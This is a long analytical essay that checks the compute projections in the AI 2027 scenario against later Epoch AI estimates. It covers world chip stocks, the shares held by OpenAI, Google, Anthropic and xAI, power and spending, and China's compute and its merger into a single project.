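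The total for the end of 2026 has to be extrapolated. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in 2025 were between 10 million H100e, which Epoch treats as a minimum, and 13 million, which assumes the stock tripled that year. Multiplying by 2.5 gives sales of 25 to 33 million in 2026 and a stock of 45 to 53 million by the end of the year. If the stock tripled again, as Epoch thought likely in May, it would reach 60 million. Dean's 40 million therefore looks low, and even without retirements his figure would be 45 million, the bottom of this range.

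Google's chips are one reason sales have grown so quickly. Broadcom, which produces them for Google, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. Dean estimates that the whole world made 2 million H100e in 2023.

The total has to grow 2.24-fold a year to go from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 108 to 137 million. If growth is 2.2-fold, which Europe 2031's forecast gives as the current rate, it will reach about 97 million. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth is slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips (the series that includes the R200) by July 2026. So 100 million still looks like a reasonable forecast, and is more likely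 to be too low than too high.

The power estimates are the weakest part of the table. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, but Europe 2031's forecast puts the world's capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* supports the higher figure. The 15 million H100e in its first release would alone draw more than 10 GW, and data centres typically need about twice what their chips draw. If power per H100e stays at double Dean's estimate, the 100 million H100e of 2027 will need about 125 GW instead of 62. He doesn't list power as a limit on growth, but at 125 GW it might become one.

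Funding has been less of a constraint. Epoch AI expects yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion during 2026, a level Dean's table reaches only in 2027.

### How an error in the total changes a share

If the world had 125 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of 100 million, a company that the forecaster had assigned a fixed number of chips would have a smaller share, while a company assigned a percentage would keep the same share and have more chips.

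| World total (million H100e) | Share of a company with 20 million H100e | Chips of a company with a 20 percent share (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25% | 16 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 125 | 16% | 25 |

Estimates of current shares usually start with a number of chips, such as OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Dividing that by Dean's 18 million instead of Epoch's 20 million raises OpenAI's share by only about one percentage point. Uncertainty about OpenAI's own chip count affects the share more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, or 6 to 11 percent of the 20 million.

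Dean mostly sets his 2027 shares as percentages and multiplies them by the total, so a mistake in the total doesn't change them. If the world had 125 million H100e, OpenBrain would still have 20 percent of them and the same multiple of China's compute, but it would have a quarter more chips for training, experiments and AI researchers than he forecast. Since he expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, a quarter more equals about two months of growth.

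Applying the same shares to a larger world total assumes that everyone's supply grows in proportion. Dean has no separate model of Chinese chip production, so a larger world total gives China more chips. But China's supply depends partly on its own factories and on export controls, so it could grow more slowly than the rest of the world's. If China had 12 million H100e either way, its share would be 12 percent of a world total of 100 million but 9.6 percent of 125 million, while OpenBrain's share stayed at 20 percent.

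## AI 2027: the leading company's rise from 5 to 20 percent

Dean sets the leading company's 2027 share as a percentage, so we can't tell whether 20 percent is right from an accurate count of the world's chips. To reach that figure, he estimates how much compute OpenAI rented at the end of 2024, projects how many chips the big American companies will buy, and then decides which AI labs will use them. The first two steps rest on reported spending, but the last is mostly judgement.

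### The starting point

OpenAI expected to spend about $5.4 billion on computing in 2024. If it rented an average of 250,000 H100e, as Dean estimates, it paid roughly $2.50 an hour for each. That price is plausible, since rents for an H100 fell from around $3 to a little over $2 that year. Dean assumes that most of the growth came late in the year and that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e by December, or 5.4 percent of a world stock of 8.5 million.

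Epoch AI has since estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 in two ways. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.6 GW of capacity at that time, which implies about 384,000 H100e. Its reported cloud bill implies about 506,000. Dean's figure lies between the two. Epoch AI trusts the lower estimate more, but it also puts the world total lower than Dean does, at about 7 million H100e, so OpenAI's share still comes out at 5.5 percent.

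Dean was further off on Anthropic. He gives it 360,000 H100e, or 4 percent of the world's stock, and attributes much of that to a new cluster of 400,000 Amazon chips. Epoch AI estimates 209,000, with an upper bound just under 300,000. Perhaps Dean counted chips that were not yet running. OpenAI probably began 2025 with nearly twice Anthropic's compute, but Dean's figures put it only about a quarter ahead.

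### From announced spending to chips

For 2025, Dean works from companies' announced budgets. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI. Dean expects 70 percent of that, or $56 billion, to go to AI servers, up from 55 percent in 2024. He divides the $56 billion by about $23,000 per H100e to get 2.4 million H100e. Microsoft paid about $39,000 per H100e in 2024. The price falls because a B200 does 2.5 times the work of an H100 and costs only a little more ($50,000 against $40,000, by his estimate).

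| Company | Announced 2025 spending | Share for AI servers | Spent on AI servers | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | 70% | $56 billion | 2.4 million |
| Amazon | $100 billion | 48% | $48 billion | 2.2 million |
| Google | $75 billion | 58% | $44 billion | 2.2 million |
| Meta | $65 billion | 54% | $35 billion | 1.6 million |
| xAI | not used | not used | $30 billion | 1.3 million |

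The percentages for AI servers matter a lot, and they are guesses. Dean raises Amazon's from 33 percent in 2024 and Google's from 42 percent. Together the five companies would add 9.7 million H100e, or 88 percent of the 11 million he expects the world to make in 2025, up from 65 percent in 2024. That would leave 1.3 million for Oracle, CoreWeave, China and everyone else, which seems too little, since Oracle and CoreWeave supply OpenAI.

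These purchases would have brought Google's total to about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 million. Meta would have had 2.7 million, compared with an estimated 2.3 million. The largest relative error is for xAI, which would have had 1.5 million, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of 600,000 to 700,000.

### Who owns the chips in 2027, and who uses them

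For the years after 2025, Dean stops using budgets and instead adjusts each company's 2024 share according to how well he expects it to do. Microsoft grows because OpenAI needs chips, and Amazon because Anthropic does. Google grows more slowly because it starts with so many chips. Meta loses share because its models, most of which anyone can download, bring in less revenue. Smaller American firms get crowded out.

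| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | about 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| The leading AI company itself | none | 6% |
| Other American companies | 18% | 9% |
| China's four big technology companies | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

Amazon's 2024 share is what remains after subtracting the others from 100 percent. In Dean's table, the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rises only from 62 to 63 percent in three years. Actual ownership has become concentrated faster: by Epoch AI's count, those four companies and Oracle owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025.

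The list of users is very different. Dean assumes for illustration that OpenAI is still the leading company in 2027, so OpenAI's row also represents OpenBrain.

| AI developer | Share used, end of 2024 | Share used, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google (general AI only) | 6% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Meta (general AI only) | 4% | 6% |

OpenBrain owns less than a third of the compute it uses. Dean expects the leading company to start building its own data centres in late 2026, when its annualised revenue reaches $50 billion, and to spend about $90 billion on them. At his 2027 price of $15,000 per H100e, that buys 6 million H100e, or 6 percent of the world's stock. The company rents the other 14 million. That is more than three-quarters of the compute Microsoft would own, so either Microsoft rents most of its compute to OpenBrain or OpenBrain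 also rents from several other clouds.

Revenue has grown quickly enough for this plan. Anthropic's was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year by May 2026. But Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both own very little of the hardware they use. Dean marks the leading company's ownership as one of his more uncertain figures, and it matters little for the race as long as cloud companies keep renting out their hardware.

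The figure for Google looks too high for a different reason. Dean projects that it will use 90 percent of its chips for its own general AI work in 2027, up from about 30 percent in 2024, which would leave almost nothing to rent out. Google expects slightly more than half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. Some of that runs Google's own models for business customers, but some goes to outside companies, including Anthropic. Epoch AI's central estimate is that DeepMind used 46 percent of Google's running chips at the end of 2025. If that fraction held and Google kept a quarter of the world's compute, DeepMind would have 11 or 12 percent of the world's compute in 2027 instead of 16.

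### Growth of 3.4 times a year

In Dean's forecast, the world's stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it by about 1.5, so the company's compute grows by a factor of roughly 3.4 a year. Over three years, OpenAI's compute grows 39-fold, from 460,000 H100e to 18 million.

In the forecast's section on training runs, Dean has the leading company's share growing 1.4 times a year. Starting from 5.4 percent, the share would reach 15 percent after three years at that rate, or 18 percent at 1.5 times a year. To reach 20 percent in three years, it would have to grow 1.55 times a year.

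The share rises from one model's training run to the next. The last column is the number of chips OpenBrain has working on each model, calculated by multiplying the three columns before it.

| Model | Training period | World compute (million H100e) | OpenBrain's share | Fraction used for training | Chips training the model (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 40% | 0.24 |
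| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 | 9% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 | 14% | 36% | 1.9 |
| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | 60 | 16% | 24% | 2.3 |
| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | 80 | 18% | 20% | 2.9 |

These numbers fit the training compute Dean gives for the models. Agent-2, for example, is trained on 1.9 million H100e for twelve months. At 30 percent of peak speed, these chips perform about 1.8 × 10^28 operations, which Dean rounds to 2 × 10^28. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add 10^28 operations of training to what came before.

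Most of the increase in share comes early. OpenBrain's share rises by more than half in the roughly eleven months between the middle of Agent-1's training and the middle of Agent-2's, and by less than a third over the following year. By then its compute is growing mainly because the whole industry's is. The forecast therefore depends most on one company pulling away from the rest in 2026.

### Where the figures disagree

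The compute numbers in *AI 2027*'s story, footnotes and supplements don't always match, though some of the differences are harmless. Dean's summary gives the largest two or three companies 15 to 20 percent each at the end of 2027, while the story gives OpenBrain 20 percent. Both can be true, since his user table has OpenAI at 20 percent and Google at 16. The story is also about four months ahead of Dean's supplement. It gives OpenBrain 20 percent in August 2027, while the supplement has it using an average of 12 million of the world's roughly 70 million H100e that summer, or 17 percent.

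The mismatch for late 2025 is larger. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe OpenBrain's network of data centres at that point as 2.5 million H100e, with $100 billion spent and 2 GW of power. Dean's 9 percent of 18 million H100e is only 1.6 million. The scenario depends on the larger number, so it isn't a typo. In another footnote, OpenBrain can train a model with 10^28 operations in 150 days, which works with 2.5 million H100e at 30 percent of peak speed but would take about 240 days with 1.6 million. At Dean's growth rate, OpenBrain wouldn't have 2.5 million until about May 2026. Neither Kokotajlo and Lifland nor Dean reconciles the two numbers.

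Dean writes that xAI will use all the compute it owns, but he has it owning 9 percent and using 12. He probably meant 9 for both, since the shares of all users, including China and the rest of the world, then add up to almost exactly 100 percent. With xAI using 12 percent, they add up to about 103.

Dean's figures for Meta are similarly inconsistent. He gives it 9 percent of 100 million H100e, which is 9 million, but writes 7.5 million. The smaller number fits the rest of his forecast better. He has Meta using 80 percent of its compute for general AI, and 80 percent of 7.5 million is 6 million. That is 6 percent of the total, the share he gives Meta as a user of compute.

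The American total doesn't match either. In the story, all US companies together have 70 percent of the world's compute in August 2027. In Dean's tables, they own 87 percent and use about 77 percent at the end of that year. Chips rented to or used by people abroad would account for 10 points of the 17-point gap in ownership, which leaves 7 points unexplained.

Dean writes that his projections for the "leading AI company" could be read as describing the top one to three companies, because he is unsure how far one of them will get ahead. That explains the difference between 15 and 20 percent, but not the inconsistencies in the figures for the late-2025 cluster, xAI and Meta, which look like leftovers from different drafts. None of these inconsistencies changes OpenBrain's 20 percent at the end of 2027, but they are a reason not to take any single figure as precise to within a few points.

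### What the labs had at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published compute estimates for five American labs in September 2026. The most certain is for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity for the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's cloud providers bought Nvidia chips in the same mix as everyone else, calculates the power draw of each kind of server, and converts the capacity into 1.74 million H100e. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion is nearly the same, at 1.64 million. The estimates for Google and Meta are much less certain because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

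To compare these estimates with the forecast, the table below divides each one by the 20 million H100e that manufacturers had sold, the total that best matches Dean's way of counting. The last column shows the share each company would have had if its share had risen at a steady rate from Dean's 2024 figure to his 2027 figure, taking xAI's as 9 percent.

| Developer | H100e used, end of 2025 (range) | Share of chips sold | Share on Dean's path |
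|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 3.1% | 3.3% |

The match is very close for every company. Some of that is luck, since the ranges for Google and Meta are wide enough to fit many forecasts. OpenAI's match owes less to luck because the estimate is fairly tight, and 8.7 percent is also close to the 9 percent Dean assigned to Agent-1's training period. The five labs together had 31 percent of the chips sold, up from about 21 percent in Dean's estimate for 2024.

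Epoch AI's range of 10 to 15 percent for OpenAI covers only running chips, so it doesn't show that the company's share is above Dean's 9 percent.

OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e, while Dean had expected it to grow 3.4-fold. But the world's stock of compute also grew faster than he expected, nearly tripling, so OpenAI's share rose by about the factor he had forecast.

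### Power and money in 2026 and 2027

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain at 6 GW and $40 billion of computing costs in 2026, and Dean forecasts about 10 GW for the leading company in December 2027. Both power figures look close to OpenAI's plans. Third parties cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

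OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. That is above Dean's forecast for 2026, which is $30 billion in one of his tables and $40 billion in another. But OpenAI may not get more chips than he forecast. On long contracts in 2025, an H100e cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 an hour. At those prices, $50 billion rents 3.6 to 4.4 million H100e for a year, and Dean has the leading company using an average of 4 million in 2026. Rental prices rose in 2026, so OpenAI may be paying more for the amount of compute he forecast.

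Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to grow roughly fourfold again in 2026, which would bring it to about 7 million H100e by the end of the year. The world should have 45 to 60 million by then, so OpenAI's share would be 12 to 16 percent. Dean's 14 percent for Agent-2 is in the middle of that range.

The forecast is harder to meet in 2027. If "low double-digit" means 12 GW, the figure Epoch AI uses as an example, OpenAI would have 15 million H100e at the efficiency its fleet would have at the end of 2026, about 1.3 million H100e per gigawatt. It would have 20 million if the fleet becomes about a third more efficient during 2027. The world's stock will probably be between 97 and 137 million, so OpenAI's share could be anywhere from 11 to 21 percent. The extremes are unlikely because better chips would raise both OpenAI's total and the world's. Pairing the two low estimates, or the two high ones,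 gives about 15 percent.

OpenAI could reach or exceed the forecast's 10 GW and still hold less than 20 percent of the world's AI compute. Dean assumed that each H100e would need much less electricity than it has needed so far, so a gigawatt powers fewer of them than he thought. To hold 20 percent of a world stock of 97 to 137 million H100e, OpenAI would need 19 to 27 million, and 12 to 21 GW to run them.

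Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reported a single lease as large as all the capacity Dean expected the leading company to be running in December 2027. But a campus of that size normally fills up over several years, and only the part with working chips by the end of 2027 counts towards that year's share.

### One leader or several

*AI 2027* puts one company clearly in front, with its American competitors 3 to 9 months behind. The lead in compute looks smaller in Dean's user table. Google has four-fifths of OpenAI's compute in 2027, which is a gap of about two months at a growth rate of 3.4 times a year. Anthropic, with an 11 percent share, is about six months behind.

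As far as outsiders could tell, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had about the same amount of compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates for the two differ by 10 percent, and its range for DeepMind extends from well below OpenAI's figure to well above it. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI, and Meta had a little less than Anthropic.

Events over the following year have mostly helped Anthropic. In 2026 it agreed to take more capacity from Amazon and Google and to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1. About 3.5 GW more will start to arrive in 2027 under its agreement with Google and Broadcom, according to Quartz (2026). If the forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for each company are right, Anthropic will catch up with OpenAI in power capacity by the end of 2026.

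Anthropic and OpenAI look less equal when compared by spending. Anthropic's compute spending was reportedly doubling to about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, roughly half of OpenAI's planned rate for the year. In 2025 Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power but about 42 percent of its spending. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year and that its Amazon and Google chips are cheaper to rent. The 2025 estimate of Anthropic's power comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. A competitor isn't an ideal source, but OpenAI had more reason to understate Anthropic's power than to overstate it.

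xAI has gone the opposite way from Dean's forecast, which has it using everything it owns. SpaceX, its parent company, reported 1.4 GW of AI capacity in June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, according to Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*. If Musk's schedule for the rest of the year holds, the company will own about 3.3 million H100e in December, or 6 to 7 percent of the world's stock, which is ahead of a steady path to 9 percent. But it has let Colossus 1 to Anthropic and agreed to rent some 110,000 more processors to Google from October. It is becoming a landlord to the labs it was supposed to compete with, and its user share will be lower than its owner share.

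These deals favour a small group of leading companies over a single leader. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps growing a third faster than the industry's, as in Epoch AI's illustration, they will have 27 to 35 percent at the end of 2027. Dean's forecast for the two companies adds up to 31 percent, so he may well be right about their combined share. He splits it 20 to 11, but an even split of the projected 27 to 35 percent would leave each with 13 to 18 percent.

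## AI 2027: China's 12 percent and its merger into one project

*AI 2027* keeps China's share of the world's compute at roughly 12 percent between 2024 and 2027, while the fraction of that compute used by a single project rises from very little to nearly all. DeepCent's share grows because the Chinese state gives it other companies' chips, whereas OpenBrain's grows because it pulls ahead of its American competitors. China's national share is better grounded than the merged fraction because it rests on estimates of who bought which chips, while the merged fraction depends on a guess about what the Chinese leadership will decide.

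### The starting point in 2024

Dean estimates that China had 14 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2024. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the four big Chinese technology companies, own 9 percent, or about 765,000 H100e. Dean also counts half of the 9 percent assigned to the rest of the world, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, which adds about 380,000. The total is 1.15 million H100e, or 13.5 percent before rounding.

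The assumption that Chinese users had half of that compute is a guess, not based on a count of Malaysian data centres or their customers. China's share would be about 11 percent if Chinese users had a quarter of it and about 16 percent if they had three quarters.

Most of this compute ran recommendation systems and other ordinary internet services. Dean assumes that 20 percent of it went to general AI, or about 230,000 H100e for all the Chinese labs combined, which is 3 percent of the world's stock. He estimates that Anthropic alone had 360,000. Epoch AI's lower estimate for Anthropic, 209,000, is still close to the total for the Chinese labs.

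He expects the four companies' share to fall only from 9 percent to 8 percent by the end of 2027. Export controls make chips harder to get, but he thinks the United States will keep enforcing them badly, and that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will produce large quantities of chips about three years behind Nvidia's. Even a flat share requires very fast growth, since China would need about eleven times the compute it used in 2024 to have 13 percent of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027.

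### Three million H100e in mid-2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate China's total compute in mid-2026 by starting with 1.5 million H100e in mid-2025 and adding what they expect China to acquire over the following year.

| Source | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in China, mid-2025 | not given | not given | 1,500,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 7.5 | 450,000 |
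| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2 million | 0.4 | 800,000 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | about 1 million | 0.25 | 250,000 |
| Total, mid-2026 | | | 3,000,000 |

Dean forecasts that the world's stock will grow from 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later. At a steady growth rate, it would be about 27 million in mid-2026, and China's 3 million would be 11 percent of that. The story's 12 percent implies a world total of 25 million, which Dean's forecast reaches around the end of May, about a month earlier. In mid-2025, China's 1.5 million out of about 12.4 million is almost exactly 12 percent.

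The conversions for individual chips are less certain than the sum. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* puts the 910C's total processing performance at 12,032, which is 0.76 of an H100. Two million of them would then equal 1.5 million H100e instead of 800,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers judge the 910C to perform about 60 percent as well as an H100, which would still make the total 1.2 million.

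The most likely explanation for the 0.4 is that Kokotajlo and Lifland counted each of the 910C's two processor dies as a chip. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Huawei probably meant the 910C to double the performance of its predecessor, the 910B, by doubling the number of active cores. It does this by joining two dies in one package. One die equals 0.38 of an H100, so two million dies equal 760,000 H100e, close to the 800,000 in the table.

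The legal imports, by contrast, may be overcounted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US stopped sales in April 2025, and converts them to 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. At that rate a million H20s are worth 150,000 H100e instead of 250,000. Strictly, the H20 should not count at all, because it falls below Dean's minimum for an AI-relevant chip. But leaving it out would understate what China can do with it, because it has unusually fast memory and ChinaTalk argues that it may beat the H100 at running finished models.

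If the 910Cs are whole chips worth 0.76 H100e each and the H20s are worth 0.15, China has 3.6 million H100e in mid-2026, or 13.5 percent of the world total. If the 910Cs are dies, China has about 2.9 million, or nearly 11 percent. The story's 12 percent falls within that range, so the questionable conversions don't affect the estimate much.

Of the 1.5 million H100e that China adds during the year, legal imports supply only a sixth. Smugglers bring in 30 percent of the new compute with about 2 percent of the new chips. More than half comes from Huawei, but the AI Futures Project says in *Why America Wins*, its follow-up on the race with China, that Huawei's best chips still used wafers from TSMC, and that tighter controls would limit Huawei to the wafers it could smuggle. It expects large numbers of homegrown chips only in the early 2030s. Keeping China's share at 12 percent therefore assumes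 that American enforcement stays weak.

### How the merger proceeds

In the story, China's leader commits to a national AI effort in mid-2026. He makes the AI companies share information, and over the next year their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The government builds the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure homes and offices for the researchers.

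Companies pool their work gradually. At first they exchange only ideas, because their chips are busy with jobs already started. By the end of 2026 they share model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide the work among their data centres. One campus might train a new model while another generates training data and a third runs experiments.

In AI 2027, a collective led by DeepCent has "almost 50 percent" of China's compute in mid-2026. That is about 1.5 million H100e, or between 5 and 6 percent of the world's stock. The figure overstates the compute DeepCent has for a single project, because the companies in the collective share only ideas at this point.

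From that point, more than 80 percent of China's new chips go to the CDZ. The site already has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world, but it will not have enough chips to use that power for at least a year, and one or two American companies have larger networks spread over several sites. In reality, China had nothing on that scale in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

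By February 2027, when China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, the CDZ has 2 million H100e, or 40 percent of the national total, which implies 5 million H100e in the whole country. The 40 percent follows if China's compute has doubled since early 2026 and 80 percent of the new half went to the CDZ. But the 80 percent rule starts only in mid-2026, when China already has 3 million H100e. The CDZ should then have received 80 percent of the next 2 million, which is 1.6 million H100e, or 32 percent of the total.

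Kokotajlo and Lifland don't give DeepCent's total compute for that month, but they write that OpenBrain has twice as much. Dean puts the leading company's average use at 7 million H100e in early 2027, so DeepCent would have about 3.5 million. That equals the 2 million at the CDZ plus the 1.5 million the collective had in mid-2026, which suggests that the older chips stayed where they were and the CDZ was built up with new ones.

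In August 2027 the CDZ holds 60 percent of China's compute, or 5 million H100e. DeepCent uses another 15 percent, about 1.25 million, at other sites for less important work. The CDZ has gained 3 million H100e since February, which is 90 percent of the compute China added in that time. This fits with AI 2027's statement that China had begun to send close to 100 percent of its new chips there.

| Date | World (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | At the CDZ (million H100e) | All of DeepCent (million H100e) | CDZ's share of the world | DeepCent's share of the world |
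|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 27 | 3 | few or none | 1.5 | about 0% | 5.6% |
| February 2027 | 47 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4% | 7.5% |
| August 2027 | 70 | 8.3 | 5 | 6.25 | 7% | 9% |
| December 2027 | 100 | 13 | 9 | 11.7 | 9% | 12% |

The world totals for the first three dates are interpolated between Dean's year-end figures. The December row combines a chart in *AI 2027*, in which the CDZ's share of Chinese compute reaches 70 percent, with Dean's estimate that China will have 13 percent of the world's compute and use 90 percent of its share for general AI.

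The team appears to have allowed for China's worse chips in its power figures. The CDZ draws 2 GW in February and 4 GW in August, or 1 kW and then 0.8 kW per H100e. Dean's world averages are 0.7 kW for 2026 and 0.55 kW for 2027, so Chinese compute uses about 45 percent more electricity per H100e.

### Why DeepCent never gets everything

A good part of China's compute stays outside the merged project, even though the state orders the merger. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, much of this hardware runs the rest of the economy, above all the recommendation systems of internet companies and social networks, and much of it sits in small clusters too far apart to be useful together. New chips don't all go to the CDZ because companies had already ordered many of them for other purposes and don't want to give up everything.

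Security concerns also keep some of China's chips out of its main effort. After China steals Agent-2, the American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut the CDZ off from outside networks. Older data centres lack that protection, so by August China keeps its main effort out of them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same limits to the United States. American companies together hold about 70 percent of the world's compute in 2027, but they think a government that wanted to merge it all could easily use only 50 percent of the world's compute, or 71 percent of the American total. The rest is in small clusters, needed for critical applications or poorly secured. The American share is close to the 75 percent of Chinese compute that DeepCent controls in August.

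### Figures that don't match

*AI 2027* and its supplements give China's share of the world's compute as 10, 12, 13, 14 and 15 percent in different places. Some of the variation comes from rounding. Dean calculates 13.5 percent for 2024 and rounds it to 14, but a few paragraphs later he projects that China's share will "stay" at around 13.

The 12 percent may be slightly lower than Dean's figure because Kokotajlo and Lifland count only chips in China, while Dean also counts chips that Chinese companies use in Malaysia and Singapore. But Dean's own summary also has China holding a steady 12 percent, which his detailed section doesn't support. He may have taken that figure from his estimate for the merged project, since 90 percent of 13 percent is just under 12.

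The 15 percent comes from *Why America Wins*, in which the AI Futures Project puts the American share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75 percent, China's at 15 and everyone else's at 10, and expects those shares to last through 2027. Its spending figures imply a lower share for China. It reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that export controls made their compute about 60 percent more expensive. They would therefore get about 16 percent as much compute as the American companies, compared with the 20 percent implied by shares of 15 and 75. If that ratio held and everyone else kept buying in proportion to the United States, China's share would drift towards 12 percent.

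Dean's 13 percent for 2027 is the most puzzling figure. For 2024 he added half of the rest of the world's compute to what the four Chinese companies own. For 2027 he gives the four companies 8 percent and the rest of the world 5 percent, so the same method yields 10.5 percent. He writes that smuggling to other Chinese organisations will make China's total "significantly higher" than the four companies' share, which could supply the missing 2.5 points. But his list of owners already adds up to 100 percent, so those other organisations can only be in the rest of the world's 5 percent. To reach 13, China would have to use all of that 5 percent, and Europe, Japan and the Gulf states would get nothing from the data centres they own. Chinese companies might instead rent the difference from American clouds, though Dean doesn't mention this.

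The 10.5 percent figure also fits China's chip acquisitions better. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, China acquires about 10 percent of the world's new compute. If it kept doing so, it would end 2027 with a little over 10 million H100e. To reach 13 million, it would need nearly 14 percent of the new compute over the last eighteen months of the forecast, and neither Dean nor Kokotajlo and Lifland explain why its share would rise so much. The story's "only 10%" for August 2027 may come from an earlier version of the same calculation.

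Dean is also inconsistent about how much Chinese compute went to general AI before the merger. He gives 20 percent for 2024, but in his projection for 2027 he writes that China will dedicate 90 percent "as opposed to 40%", raising the project from 2 percent of the world's compute to 12. Only the 20 percent figure is compatible with a starting point of 2 or 3 percent. With 40 percent, China's labs would have had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, the same as he gives OpenAI. He may have meant the 40 percent as the level just before the merger, since Kokotajlo and Lifland have almost half of China's compute working for the collective by mid-2026.

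*AI 2027* also gives inconsistent figures for the merger. It has "almost all" of China's compute working for DeepCent in August 2027, but the accompanying note gives 60 percent plus 15. The summary page, under events of 2026, gives the CDZ alone 10 percent of the world's compute. At the end of that year, 10 percent of Dean's world total would be 4 million H100e, nearly every AI chip in China. The notes give the CDZ 2 million two months later. The summary's 10 percent is probably the figure for the whole project.

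These discrepancies affect the comparison with OpenBrain less than they might, because the versions that give China a larger share of compute don't always give DeepCent a larger part of that share.

| Source | Date | China's share | Fraction merged | DeepCent's share | US leader's share | DeepCent relative to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | August 2027 | 10% | "almost all" | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
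| Kokotajlo and Lifland | August 2027 | 12% | 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.5 |
| Dean | December 2027 | 13% | 90% | 12% | 20% | 0.6 |
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | 15% | two-thirds | 10% | 15–20% | 0.5–0.7 |

The leader's 17 percent in the second row is Dean's figure for that summer. In every version, DeepCent has between half and about two-thirds of the American leader's compute.

### What merging gains

A country's compute helps it in a race only to the extent that one project can use it. In the AI Futures Project's figures, China has 15 percent of the world's compute and the United States has 75 percent, five times as much. But China puts two-thirds of its compute into one project, which gives that project 10 percent of the world's total. The largest American company has 20 percent, a little over a quarter of its country's compute. Because China's compute is 2.5 times as concentrated, its leading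 project has half as much compute as the largest American company.

Before the merger, China's compute was no more concentrated than that of the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's compute, against 5 to 10 percent for OpenAI. On Dean's figures, China's compute for general AI grows about 50-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027, somewhat more than OpenAI's. Having more chips accounts for 11-fold growth, and raising the share used for general AI from 20 to 90 percent accounts for the other factor of 4.5.

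Once DeepCent has 90 percent of China's compute, its compute can grow no faster than the country's total. OpenBrain can still gain far more by consolidation, because its American competitors hold another 50 percent of the world's compute. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to take the competitors' data centres and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. Its lead over DeepCent, which has 10 percent, would grow from twofold to fivefold.

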